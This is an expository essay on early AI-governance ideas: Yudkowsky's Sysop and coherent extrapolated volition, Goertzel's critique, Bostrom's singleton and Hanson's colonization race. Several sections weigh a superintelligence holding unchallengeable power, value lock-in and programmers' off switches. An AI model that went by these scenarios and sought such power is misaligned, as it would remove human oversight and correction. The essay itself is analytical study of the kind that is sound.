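Yudkowsky expected the first Friendly AI to have, potentially, close to absolute physical power. He called it the "Transition Guide" because its purpose was to develop nanotechnology safely and guide humanity through the singularity. He thought it would probably then create or become a "Sysop" (system operator), which would act as an operating system for all the matter in human space.

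Under a Sysop, nobody could kill, harm or alter another person without permission, any more than they could break a law of physics. In a footnote, Yudkowsky imagined a man who could do anything he liked with the matter he owned, but who would get an error message if he tried to make a laser and aim it at a neighbour's house. Everyone alive could either upload and receive a six-billionth of the solar system, or stay on Earth. Uploads might make so many copies of themselves that they fell into poverty within seconds, so Yudkowsky suggested that anyone creating a new person might have to give them enough computing power to live on.

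He preferred a single system, a Sysop, partly because it would prevent two dangers he thought Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* overlooked. In the novel, uploads live peacefully in many independent communities. He argued that if each new AI founded its own community, one would eventually attack and destroy everybody who lacked perfect defences. If all the communities did have perfect defences, a ruler could torture trillions of people and nobody could stop it.

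Yudkowsky expected people to object that nobody should have as much power as the Sysop, his hypothetical governing AI. He answered that an AI would have no tendency to abuse power because, unlike humans, it hadn't evolved one. He may have been right about the AI's motives, but an AI with no desire for power could still do enormous harm by misunderstanding what people need, and people living under the Sysop would have nowhere else to go.

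Yudkowsky insisted that the AI, not its programmers, would decide whether to create a Sysop. It would create one only if it predicted that this was the best way to help people, and there would be no reason for one if someone showed that many separate communities would be safe. The programmers still had to give the AI the values it needed to make that judgement. In 2001 he mostly assumed values based on individual consent: the AI should prevent involuntary pain, death and alteration, and otherwise try to do what people asked.

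Consent doesn't settle every case. Yudkowsky quoted a passage from Egan in which citizens can go mad and suffer for ages because their minds are too damaged to ask for help. He asked, among other things, whether they could have authorised help in advance.

He also sketched a way to get the AI's values from humanity as a whole rather than from its programmers' personalities, which became the basis of his next proposal. If one combined everybody's preferences, he thought, the selfish ones would mostly cancel out, because each favors a different person, while the altruistic ones would add up like the light in a laser. Suppose 95% of people agree that two children should split a candy bar equally, and each of the other 5% wants to own the solar system. The 5% disagree with each other, so they have no effect on the result.

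### What people would want

Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains it. He decides on box A, but the diamond is in box B. His "volition", as Yudkowsky used the word, is box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was. Giving him box A would carry out his request without helping him.

It's easy to predict what Fred would choose if he knew one more fact. It's much harder to predict what he would want a superintelligence to do if he has never heard of computers. The AI would need a detailed model of his mind and a procedure for predicting how he would change as he learned and reflected. Yudkowsky called this procedure a "dynamic". Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies it to all of humanity. His definition has eight clauses:

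- "Knew more": the AI corrects people's factual mistakes, as it does with the boxes.
- "Thought faster": it works out what they would conclude with more time or more mental ability. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week of thought.
- "Were more the people we wished we were": it takes account of desires that people wish they didn't have. Fred claims that he wants to kill Steve to protect others. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so killing Steve isn't part of his volition.
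- "Had grown up farther together": it predicts how people would influence each other, since nobody develops alone in a padded cell.
- "Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges": if the result depends on decisions that humanity hasn't made yet, the AI keeps the options open.
- "Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere": it acts on what people agree about, and takes account of how strongly and consistently they want it as well as how many of them do.
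- "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated": people's own wishes determine which of their desires it should count.
- "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted": it can rewrite or replace the whole procedure if that is what people would want.

In a June 2004 message to the SL4 list, Yudkowsky rejected the idea of the AI as a servant that first finds out what people want and then supplies it. An AI with the goal of satisfying people might change them so that they were easier to satisfy. Under CEV, the AI instead treats its decisions as an approximation of what extrapolated humankind would decide. If people wouldn't decide to have their desires simplified, the AI shouldn't simplify them.

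Yudkowsky used three rough measures of how far to trust a prediction. "Spread" is unpredictability. For example, there might be a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse a banana if you had one but complain if you didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now. You would readily agree with a short-distance conclusion once you heard it, and might agree with a medium-distance one after years of education and argument. You could not understand a long-distance one.

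Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need much less agreement to forbid something than to command it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Forbidding one narrow outcome restricts the future far less than commanding one, because nearly every other outcome stays open. He also wanted a young AI to call a programmer or shut down safely, instead of guessing, when its predictions were too chaotic.

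The line between forbidding and commanding isn't always this clear. Forbidding death from curable diseases, for instance, amounts to commanding someone to cure them. Much would depend on how the programmers described each choice.

### A temporary procedure with an off switch

Yudkowsky said in the text itself that it was already obsolete, two days after he wrote it. He realised that he had confused using CEV as an "initial dynamic", a procedure for deciding what should happen first, with using it as a permanent arrangement, or "Nice Place to Live". His rules for weighing agreement suited a permanent arrangement, but they could make the initial procedure too hard to change, since people would have to compromise even on how to get rid of compromise. He therefore decided that a strong enough agreement might rewrite the procedure entirely. He now considered the rule that made forbidding easier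 than commanding a possible feature of the permanent arrangement, and thought it belonged in the initial procedure only if it didn't prevent improvements.

The encyclopedia entry *Coherent extrapolated volition* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky described the concept itself as outdated. The 2004 text supports only the narrower claim that he changed his account of CEV and warned that he might scrap it in 2005, but still proposed it as a starting point.

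The initial procedure would in effect work out what code humanity wants to run. The answer might be a legislature, a different kind of AI or no AI at all. Yudkowsky therefore thought that the programmers didn't have to get everything right the first time, as long as their procedure was good enough to find a better one. Some mistakes are easier to correct this way than others. If the AI underestimates how much people value privacy, a better prediction can fix the error, but if the programmers wrongly exclude a group from the count, the people who are counted may choose to leave that group out of the next version too.

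As a further safeguard, the programmers might appoint a "Last Judge", someone broad-minded who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Yudkowsky wasn't sure this was wise, because he thought even a good future would contain something horrifying to people today. Many Americans in 1800 would have been appalled by America in 2000, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge from 1800 might have vetoed much moral progress. But without a judge, nobody outside the system would look at the result before it became irrevocable.

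Until then, Yudkowsky allowed the programmers to stop the AI but not to adjust its conclusions: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." If humanity's volition turned out badly, they could try again with a different definition, for example by extrapolating from an idealised person with an initial push towards altruism. He thought three attempts were acceptable, but that looking through sixteen for a good one would be a sign of failure. Being able to try again gives the programmers a little control over the outcome. Yudkowsky calculated that three attempts would give them 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-two logarithm of three).

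### Why everyone should have a say

In 1999, Yudkowsky had named himself as the person to decide how to program the AI. By 2004 he thought programmers were ordinary people who deserved no larger vote than anyone else and were likely to be wrong. He complained that other people's plans for AI morality usually consisted of a few great principles, with no way to correct them if they were mistaken. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, and an AI that followed only ten of them might keep people safe but take away their liberty.

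Yudkowsky also had a strategic reason for proposing CEV. If the first AI will carry out its makers' values, everyone else has a reason to seize it or build their own, and CEV was meant to remove that motive. He explained how with a thought experiment in which al-Qaeda programmers, unusually careful and afraid of making a mistake, ask what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew who was building a superintelligence. They would like him to follow the Qur'an, but he would never agree. He might accept only advice that he would want them to follow too. They would tell him to extrapolate the opinions of the whole world instead of trusting his present ones. If they believe that everyone would come to accept Islam with enough knowledge and reflection, they should expect this to favour them.

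The argument depends heavily on that belief. A group would do better to fight for control of the AI if it expects most of humanity to reject its values even after long reflection, or if it doesn't trust the other side to run the procedure honestly. Yudkowsky admitted that his argument left out projects that wanted to rule the world and projects that never doubted themselves. He said he didn't know whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over.

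### When wishes agree, and when they don't

In a hypothetical village of a hundred people, sixty want to keep an old well open because they think its water cures fevers. The other forty want to close it because they dislike the family that owns it. The water actually causes the fevers. The sixty want to be healthy, so they would want to close the well if they knew this. The forty might lose their dislike of the family on reflection, but they would still want the well closed for their health. Everyone's extrapolated wishes therefore agree, and the AI only has to forbid using the well.

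The village also has one empty field. Fifty people want it for a burial ground, because they think they owe this to their ancestors. The other fifty want to build houses there for young families. The two sides agree about all the facts and still feel equally strongly after years of discussion. The AI should then leave the field alone. This is fairer than choosing a side, but it still leads to an outcome that nobody in the village wanted.

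*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later restatement on the reference website Arbital, gives two shorter examples: nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, but people might never agree on the best pizza toppings.

Nobody knows how many moral and political disputes would be settled if people knew more and reasoned better. Yudkowsky was hopeful because some disagreements rest on factual mistakes or bad reasoning, and others on impulses that people would rather not have. He also returned to his comparison with a laser, arguing that Israelis and Palestinians may hate each other, but their hatreds cancel out, while the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up because both love everyone. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because two people can both love everyone and still disagree about what is good for them, as devout followers of different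 religions often do. Further thought also sometimes clarifies people's disagreements without reducing them.

Even where wishes conflict only partly, the AI needs a way to weigh them. Yudkowsky wrote that a strong, consistent preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%, but he gave no formula. In a simple weighted sum, the minority would win only if its preference counted more than six times as much per person. The AI would therefore have to compare how strongly different people feel, and there is no agreed scale for that.

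Yudkowsky argued that if people's wishes didn't converge, the AI shouldn't force them to. It might try a few reasonable ways of asking the question, for instance by changing how far ahead it extrapolated, but "humanity doesn't want anything" was a possible answer. In a later remark quoted in LessWrong's entry on CEV, he explained that "coherent" doesn't mean that people's wishes must cohere, only that the AI should act on the parts that do.

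This makes CEV safer but less useful for Yudkowsky's purpose. He thought that careless AI projects were already on the way to destroying the world. If his own AI found too little agreement and shut itself down, one of those projects would build the next AI. The plan therefore works only if people agree at least on enough emergency measures to prevent that. This is much less to require than agreement about the good life, and probably more realistic. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want the AI to provide "emergency first aid" and leave the rest of the future to them.

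Yudkowsky discouraged people from trying many examples, a natural way to test for convergence, because he thought they enjoyed arguing about the outcome too much to get on with the technical work. He announced that members of the SL4 list would have to donate $10 to the institute to speculate about the outcome for 48 hours, or $1,000 to do so until the singularity, though they could still point out problems for free.

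### Who gets counted

The initial procedure includes only the humans alive when it starts. They could then vote to include others, such as chimpanzees. But at first, animals, future people and any conscious programs would depend on those humans' concern for them.

Yudkowsky considered how CEV could go badly wrong if only 20% of people were kind, or would become so on reflection. The other 80% might allow anyone with a computer to create conscious beings and torture them. This rule would not hurt the 80%, and the victims would have no vote because they would not exist yet. The majority might also vote to exclude the kind 20% from the next version of the procedure. Yudkowsky accepted that CEV as he had defined it allowed this.

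One questioner asked why the programmers couldn't rule out such outcomes with inalienable rights. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn about such rights only from the people who believe in them. He said that programmers who wrote in their own list would be taking over the world, and that he expected to get at least three rights wrong if he wrote down ten. He guessed that humanity would add its own bill of rights, and that the most the programmers could do was give a Last Judge an off switch. This position is consistent, but it treats two kinds of mistake very differently. A mistaken right might seriously limit what people can do for a very long time, while a missing one might allow torture on an unprecedented scale.

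He also considered giving each person an AI that followed their individual volition, so that no majority could overrule them. He thought humanity could start with a collective procedure and switch to an individual one later, but not the reverse. Separate individuals couldn't rewrite the rules governing their interactions, so the programmers would have to get those rules right the first time. An individual procedure might also fail infants, because a six-month-old doesn't want to become an adult human. An AI that extrapolated only the baby's mind might turn it into something quite different.

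The point about infants is a good one, but a collective procedure can also rule out later changes. Its first majority could adopt permanent rules, and Yudkowsky guessed that it might well impose a bill of rights forever. A minority that lost this vote would be unable to reopen the question, just as his separate individuals would be.

### Can the procedure be neutral?

Yudkowsky acknowledged that the programmers couldn't entirely avoid influencing the result. He wrote that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and that different initial definitions might lead to different stable outcomes. The al-Qaeda programmers, for example, would want the AI to extrapolate far enough for everyone to accept Islam, while others might prefer to stop much sooner. Even the rule that the AI mustn't create conscious people inside its simulations could bias its predictions. He argued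 that many small accidents also affect the future, and that if several outcomes were good by their own standards, any of them would be acceptable.

This is reasonable if all the likely outcomes are good. It's less reassuring to someone who expects to lose under one definition and win under another. The programmers might try to be fair and still find their own definition of "knew more" or "grown up farther" the most natural one.

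Yudkowsky also considered an exception to neutrality for the institute's donors. In an online discussion in about 2010, he said he looked favourably on giving their extrapolated wishes, weighted by the share of their income they had given, a single veto over the whole process. The donors would have had no detailed control, but a veto is the kind of special influence he had wanted to deny to programmers, apart from the off switch.

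Someone else in that discussion was troubled that the system would take no feedback from the people it was meant to help. A defender replied that CEV is supposed to anticipate feedback, and that what people would say is mostly predictable. But if those predictions are bad, people's actual complaints are the best evidence of it, and the AI would need to treat them as such.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

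In 2001, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel praised *Creating Friendly AI* as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. By 2010 he was disputing the Singularity Institute's main reason for wanting a Friendly AI. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he described this idea as the claim that anyone trying to build advanced AI, himself included, is highly likely to bring about an involuntary end to the human race if they succeed.

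He complained that he couldn't find a clear argument for this and had to construct one himself. It went roughly like this:

1. An advanced AI without a provably Friendly design will probably have a hard takeoff.
2. The resulting superintelligence will probably have a design typical of the vast majority of possible minds.
3. Human values are complex and fragile, and most possible minds don't fit them well enough to keep people happy or even alive.

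Goertzel agreed that the conclusion followed from these premises but didn't accept them. He also asked what "provably" meant, since a mathematical proof applies to the real world only if its assumptions are true. He still thought advanced AI carried significant risks.

The second premise is the easiest to doubt, because engineers don't pick a mind at random from all the possible ones. They choose designs that seem to do what they want, and correct them when they don't. But Yudkowsky's example of the smiling faces doesn't depend on a random choice, since the programmers in it were trying to make people happy and chose a goal that was slightly wrong. How much a slight mistake matters depends largely on the first premise. People would have time to notice the first strange behaviour and change the goal in a slow takeoff, but not in one lasting hours.

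If Goertzel was right, somebody could build a fairly benevolent AI and improve it through experience, so CEV would be one interesting proposal among several. Yudkowsky's view implied that the first team needed something at least as ambitious as CEV before the takeoff began.

### Later versions

The biggest gap in CEV is that nobody knows how to implement it. Yudkowsky thought writing it as an ordinary computer program was far beyond hopeless, and that the programmers would have to teach it to an AI that was already generally intelligent. He described what the AI should try to predict, but not how it could do so.

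In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010), Nick Tarleton tried to make the proposal respectable among scholars of machine ethics. He argued that because philosophers disagree about which moral theory is right, designers should build a system to discover what goals we would want it to have on reflection, instead of choosing a theory and programming it in. He compared this approach with other suggestions for artificial moral agents and acknowledged that important parts of the proposal were still underspecified.

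Muehlhauser and Louie Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) used evidence from psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify. It recommended theories that define value by what people would prefer under ideal conditions, as CEV does. The evidence is a good reason not to write the values down by hand, but it doesn't show that extrapolation would work, and complex values may also be harder to extrapolate. Bostrom discussed CEV in *Superintelligence* two years later.

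Scholars are still looking for ways to connect AI to human volition. In 2025 Saša Josifović published *Legal and administrative frameworks as foundations for AI alignment with human volition* in *AI and Ethics*. Law would be a very different starting point from CEV. It records what people have decided, so relying on it involves much less guesswork about what they would want. But it would also carry over more of their present mistakes, which Yudkowsky had designed CEV largely to avoid.

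Yudkowsky came to think that CEV was too complicated for the first superintelligence. On Arbital he suggested that the first should probably be a "Task AGI", a general AI that carries out limited tasks for its makers, and that CEV might be a target for the second that everyone in the project could accept. This engineering plan is more cautious, but it gives up much of CEV's strategic purpose. The makers of a Task AGI would choose its tasks, so rival groups would again have a reason to fight over it, and everyone else would have to trust the makers to build the second AI as promised.

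## The singleton: one decision-maker at the top of the world order

Yudkowsky's Sysop would have governed everyone in the solar system, and nobody could have overthrown it. A democratic world republic would be a very different government, but it might be equally secure against rivals. Bostrom called any such arrangement a "singleton", borrowing the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. He used it in an appendix to *Existential Risks*, whose first version dates from 2001. He then wrote a short paper on the idea, *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), which a journal printed in 2006.

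He defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory.

A hegemon is the strongest of several states, but it has neither of these powers in full. It may win most of its disputes, but it can't reliably stop a rival from overtaking it. A monopoly controls one market and normally answers to a government. "Dictatorship" describes who makes the decisions inside a state, while "singleton" describes how many independent decision-makers there are at the top. Either a dictatorship or a democracy could therefore be a singleton, but only if it had no foreign rivals.

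World government is the idea closest to a singleton. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* adapts the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state, defining a world government as one with a monopoly on legitimate force throughout human civilisation. A world government is only one type of singleton, because an agency might keep its supremacy by other means.

| Case | Singleton? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
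| The United Nations | No | It can't tax people or make its most powerful members obey |
| A democratic world republic | Yes, if it is secure | Voters choose its policies, but it has no rivals |
| A government of Earth with independent space colonies in reach | No | The colonies are separate powers that might threaten it |
| Several supreme governments too far apart to affect each other | Yes, each of them | None has a rival within reach |
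| A moral code that everyone follows and enforces | Possibly | It depends on how closely the code coordinates people |
| A superintelligence that only enforces background rules | Yes, if nobody can thwart it | It has supreme power even if it rarely uses it |

The hardest case is the moral code Bostrom imagined, which tells people to favour others who follow it. Once enough people do, everyone else has a selfish reason to join. If the code is detailed enough to coordinate how world society pursues its goals, he counts its followers as one agency. He also counts a world as a singleton if all its advanced cultures have come to share the same basic values. The EA Forum's entry on the term likewise requires only that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent.

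Shared values may not be enough for that. People with the same goal can still fail to exchange information or divide up the work. If two groups follow the same code but each believes the other has broken it, they might fight as rival states do. A code would need an accepted way to settle such disputes, and whoever settled them would start to look like an ordinary government.

The superintelligence in the last row could be almost undetectable in daily life. It might prevent wars and do little else, while the people under it held elections, ran businesses and disagreed about nearly everything. Bostrom warned against assuming that every singleton would be rigid, unimaginative or eager to interfere, as large human bureaucracies often are.

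He thought such different arrangements deserved a common name because they could all solve global coordination problems. In these problems, everyone would be better off if everyone behaved differently, but nobody gains by changing first.

### Evolution among minds that copy themselves

The coordination problem in the appendix to *Existential Risks* is evolution. Bostrom described his eleven steps as a suggestive narrative and not a rigorous proof. The main ones are:

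1. Evolution on Earth led from simple replicators to humans, but we could only have found ourselves somewhere that it had produced observers. Our own history is therefore weak evidence that evolution usually leads to something valuable.
2. Humans still evolve, but slowly, because each generation takes at least fifteen years or so.
3. Uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly. They could also predict what competition would favour and change themselves in advance.
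4. The activities we value may not be the most productive ones. "Hobbyists", who spend some of their resources on unproductive activities, would be at a disadvantage against minds that only work.
5. Unless something enforces property rights almost perfectly, the hobbyists may die out.
6. A society could protect them by changing what competition rewards, for example by taxing everyone else. But it would then lose ground to societies that didn't.
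7. Preventing this may therefore require a singleton.

Even if their property is secure, hobbyists can lose most of their share of the world's wealth. Suppose that they and the workers start with equal wealth, and that the hobbyists' wealth grows by 2% a year and the workers' by 3%. After 500 years the hobbyists are about 20,000 times richer than they were, but they own less than 1% of the total. Bostrom thought even this might be an existential disaster if the dominant minds did little that we would value. Without secure property, the hobbyists could lose everything.

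The argument that imperfect property rights would lead to extinction is weak. Property rights have never been perfect, yet people with expensive hobbies have often kept their property. Hobbyists only need to make robbing them unprofitable. Some might also work as hard as anyone until they were safe from competitors, then take up their hobbies. Assadi discusses this strategy, which works only if they eventually become safe and still want the hobbies then.

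Fast copying is also less of a threat to values than it first seems, because evolution needs variation as well as copies, and digital minds could check their copies for errors. A group that wanted to keep its values might do so more reliably than a human family can. Selection would still favour the workers wherever both types existed, but accidental changes need not turn the hobbyists' descendants into workers.

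The claim that competition can lead to outcomes few people would choose has better support. Assadi's main example is farming. The first farmers were less well nourished than hunter-gatherers and had more diseases, but their land could feed more people. When the two groups fought over territory, the farmers usually won, and after thousands of years nearly everyone farmed. Competition evidently still allows some disadvantageous choices, since many countries today restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and more of it might help them compete. But technology now changes so quickly that competition has little time to eliminate such choices, and that might change if progress stopped.

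Bostrom developed the argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which he had left half-written since 2001, according to an announcement that Michael Wilson quoted on the SL4 list. In one scenario, uploads gradually buy more of their mental abilities from specialised suppliers, and the most competitive combinations of these parts might eventually include no one conscious. In another, minds that do nothing but work displace those that still enjoy themselves. The first scenario would be much worse than the second, but it is also more speculative, because nobody knows whether such a combination would be unconscious or whether it would be more efficient than a whole, conscious mind.

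### Hanson's race into space

Hanson (1998) made a related argument about interstellar colonists in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. He wanted to replace astronomers' intuitions about alien societies with economic theory and find out whether colonists could have passed our solar system without leaving obvious traces.

In Hanson's model, a "seed" lands at an "oasis", such as a star, and grows into a colony that launches more seeds. The first seed to reach an oasis keeps it, because enforcing property rights against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light seems very hard. The colonists have different values, or values that can change, and each colony chooses its own strategy. Hanson assumed that this process had lasted long enough for selection to determine behaviour at the frontier.

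If *x* is the distance between one colony and the next, and *T* is the time from one landing to the next, the frontier moves at an average speed of *x*/*T*. Let *G* be the number of a colony's seeds that survive to found new colonies. At the frontier, selection favours the strategy that maximises *x*/*T* while keeping *G* at or above 1.

To see why, suppose that a typical frontier colony launches a thousand seeds and two survive. Another colony could launch earlier with only five hundred seeds, expect one to survive, and get ahead of the first. Its descendants would become the new frontier. The advantage disappears only when colonies launch so early that, on average, just one seed from each survives. A colony that spent resources on anything other than launching seeds would fall behind.

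Colonists left behind would tend to inherit their ancestors' preferences, so they would hurry after the frontier instead of building lasting civilisations. Bostrom cited this model as a prediction that, without a singleton, a race would use up the "cosmic commons", the space resources that nobody yet owns.

Hanson's actual result is a little milder. He compared the frontier to a wildfire that consumes the kindling but leaves slow-burning tree trunks mostly untouched. Colonists in a hurry might likewise ignore starlight and other resources that can't support rapid growth. This would fit a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, which found that local matter intercepted less than 1% of each star's light. Slower colonists with different preferences might later use what the first wave left.

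Hanson also listed property rights and other forms of coordination among colonies as subjects for further work. His model shows what might happen without any coordination, but it doesn't show that only a singleton could provide enough of it.

The selection effect also depends on many generations. *Space races*, a later paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists settle at short distances, so selection has many chances to act. If ships travel very far before stopping, there are few generations, and colonists might keep other strategies. In Hanson's *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Bostrom thought this era might come early, because a colonization race could be impossible to stop once it began. If he was right, a singleton would have to form before the first independent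 colonists were out of reach.

### Could anything else do the job?

Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean a future that results from competition and that almost nobody would have chosen. He considers two ways to avoid such a future without a world government: strong cooperation between independent powers, and a strong advantage for defence.

His small-scale example of cooperation is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s its members limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered places. They drew lots for a starting place and moved along by one each day, so everyone had a turn at the best places. They watched each other and needed no outside authority. On a global scale, countries successfully limited the use of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

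Military rivals have a harder problem. Suppose two countries agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed territory 60 to 40 and avoid fighting. But the stronger country could then use its new resources to demand more, so the weaker one might prefer to fight now. Perhaps future AI systems could solve this by showing each other their code, or rivals could jointly build machines to enforce their treaties.

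Assadi isn't convinced that technology will favour honesty. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write weapons-inspection software that looked trustworthy but secretly cheated. The winning program could accept an object containing very little fissile material as a genuine warhead. An AI built like today's neural networks might also understand its own code little better than we understand our brains.

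Defence could make cooperation unnecessary. The people of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers elsewhere couldn't reach them. A future society with very strong defences could likewise enjoy its hobbies and ignore more productive neighbours, but it would have to survive until those defences were ready.

Assadi combines these possibilities to set a minimum probability for an evolutionary future. The minimum is the product of three probabilities, those of no world government, no strong cooperation if there is no world government, and no strong defensive advantage if there is neither. For example, estimates of 50%, 60% and 50% would give a minimum of 15%. The calculation assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three protections are missing, which the argument about hobbyists doesn't establish. It also leaves out the chance that humanity dies out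 first.

Whether cooperation is an alternative to a singleton depends on how broadly "singleton" is defined. A worldwide agreement that reliably stopped every dangerous race would be hard to distinguish from Bostrom's self-enforcing code. If such an agreement counts as a singleton, the claim that only a singleton can solve all global coordination problems is almost true by definition, and it doesn't support a world government. If it doesn't count, the claim is much more interesting but also much more doubtful, because Alanya and the CFC agreements show that independent parties can solve at least some coordination problems on their own.

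### The case for and against

Besides evolution and the colonization race, Bostrom gave two reasons for wanting a good singleton. The first was that arms races could lead to extinction, especially with weapons based on nanotechnology, and are expensive even when nobody fights. The second was the risk of extreme inequality if one state, elite group or individual gained a decisive technological lead and used it to harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources. The winner might become a singleton anyway, but Bostrom argued that one set up beforehand could share the benefits more fairly.

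His main objection was that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad. A badly run state today may lose a war or fall behind its competitors. Its people may emigrate, adopt inventions from abroad, or see that life is better elsewhere and demand reform. None of this would help under a bad singleton. A good one might preserve different societies within itself to reduce the danger, but they would survive only as long as it allowed.

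A singleton can end arms races because nobody can challenge it, but that also means nobody outside it can correct its mistakes. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom proposed a singleton as a possible remedy for evolutionary loss and also listed several singletons among the disasters. A fundamentalist world government might permanently stop technological progress, and an egoistical upload or a few people who controlled the first superintelligence might impose their own peculiar values on everyone.

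Bostrom considered a government that stops progress much less likely than sudden extinction, but he gave substantial probability to disasters in which some person, group or machine takes over and realises only a tiny part of what was possible. So although singletons can solve coordination problems, judging whether one is desirable also requires knowing how likely a good one is compared with a bad one, which Bostrom didn't estimate.

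Creating a singleton could also be dangerous, especially if one nation tried to do it by force while others still had significant power. But Bostrom accepted force in an extreme case, where a laboratory has built the first assembler, others will soon catch up, and dangerous replicators will be much easier to make than defences. He thought a coalition should then try to persuade every nation to accept temporary regulation and monitoring, and attack any that refused if all else failed. It should use no more force than necessary, and might compensate the people of the country it attacked. A coalition that could impose these restrictions on every state, even temporarily, would already have much of a singleton's power.

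Bostrom also noted that some singletons would add layers of bureaucracy, whose drawbacks might outweigh the benefits of coordination. In other situations, he added, trying to prevent a singleton could itself take a lot of resources and be risky.

### The singleton hypothesis

The singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom regarded the question as open but thought the hypothesis more likely true than not.

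His historical evidence was that people have organised on ever larger scales, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and then to multinational organisations and regional alliances. He referred readers to the journalist Robert Wright's book *Nonzero*, and thought the trend, if extended, pointed to a singleton.

Assadi finds a similar trend in biology, from single cells to complex animals and then to animals that live in groups. But he points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world. The number of independent powers has fallen many times, but the last step, to a single power, may be different from the earlier ones. For example, states often united against a common enemy, and there would be no such enemy in a world with only one power. Britain grew from about 1% of the world economy to about 15% during the industrial revolution, and it still had rivals.

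Bostrom expected surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, better communications and AI to make a singleton easier to form, while cryptography might make a centralised one harder to form. An agency far ahead in AI or nanotechnology might stop others from catching up. People might support a singleton more willingly after a catastrophe, as the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars.

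A singleton could also come from a movement that doesn't exist yet. Assadi imagines someone in the year 600 asking whether a single state would ever control the Middle East and North Africa. The obvious candidates were the Persian and Byzantine empires, and that person would have missed Islam, which began a few years later.

The singleton hypothesis is easier to believe because it is so broad. It has no deadline, and a republic, a machine, a moral code or a general agreement about values would each make it true. For the same reason, even someone fairly confident in it can infer little from it about what kind of world to expect. They could accept it and still think that no AI project will ever take control.

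### Could a singleton last forever?

Bostrom thought a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge. But preventing rebellion isn't quite enough for permanent stability, because governments also change when leaders die and their successors want something else, or when later generations interpret the founders' instructions differently.

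Assadi, drawing on 2022 work by Lukas Finnveden and colleagues, explains how artificial general intelligence (AI able to do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people) might remove these causes of change. Such systems could store complicated values digitally and correct any copying errors. They wouldn't age, and they could keep spare copies of themselves. If their goals drifted, someone might reset them to an earlier version. Human leaders might also stay in power indefinitely if medicine could prevent ageing. This is what later writers usually mean by "lock-in", where people or machines fix some values or institutions so firmly that they last for an extremely long time.

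These are good reasons to think that a singleton run by machines could outlast any human dynasty, but they don't show that it would last forever. A system that has drifted from its original values can be reset only if something notices the drift, and whatever notices it must still have those values itself. Spare copies protect against accidents but not against a mistake they all share. Even perfectly preserved instructions may be unclear in a situation their writers never imagined.

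A very long-lived singleton might still have little effect on the distant future. Assadi notes that a world government lasting a million years would rule for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth can support life. If it then broke up, competition could resume. Finnveden also pointed out to him that the problem returns whenever civilisations from different planets meet.

A singleton could also remain supreme permanently while its policies changed. A secure world republic, for example, might change its laws after every election for a million years. In Bostrom's repressive regimes, both the supremacy and the policies would be permanent, which is why these regimes count as existential disasters. The founders could try to avoid this by giving the singleton an expiry date, but an agency able to prevent every threat to its supremacy could also ignore the date.

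## Differential technological development: changing the order in which technologies arrive

A singleton could ban a dangerous technology and enforce the ban everywhere. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom also looked for a policy that might work without a singleton, in a world of independent states. He called it "differential technological development", which means trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangers of other technologies.

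His argument goes roughly like this:

1. If a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, nobody can probably prevent its development.
2. A watertight ban is especially unlikely while states are independent, surveillance is limited, and the technology needs neither rare materials nor large factories.
3. Some bans are useful even if they leak. A few illegal producers of ozone-destroying chemicals do limited damage. But one destructive nanobot that can copy itself in the wild might be enough to kill everyone.
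4. People can still influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps which arrives first.
5. They should use this influence to get protection before danger.

Delaying a weapon is harder than speeding up a defence. It requires slowing whoever would otherwise build the weapon first, which raises most of the same problems as a ban, though a delay can do some good even if it eventually fails. A single government or donor can speed up a defence without anyone else's agreement.

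In nanotechnology, Bostrom wanted defences in place before many independent powers had offensive weapons, because a secret that many people share is extremely hard to contain. In an invented example, dangerous replicators would arrive in 2040 and a reliable shield in 2050. Delaying the replicators by four years and bringing the shield forward by six would close the ten-year gap without a permanent ban.

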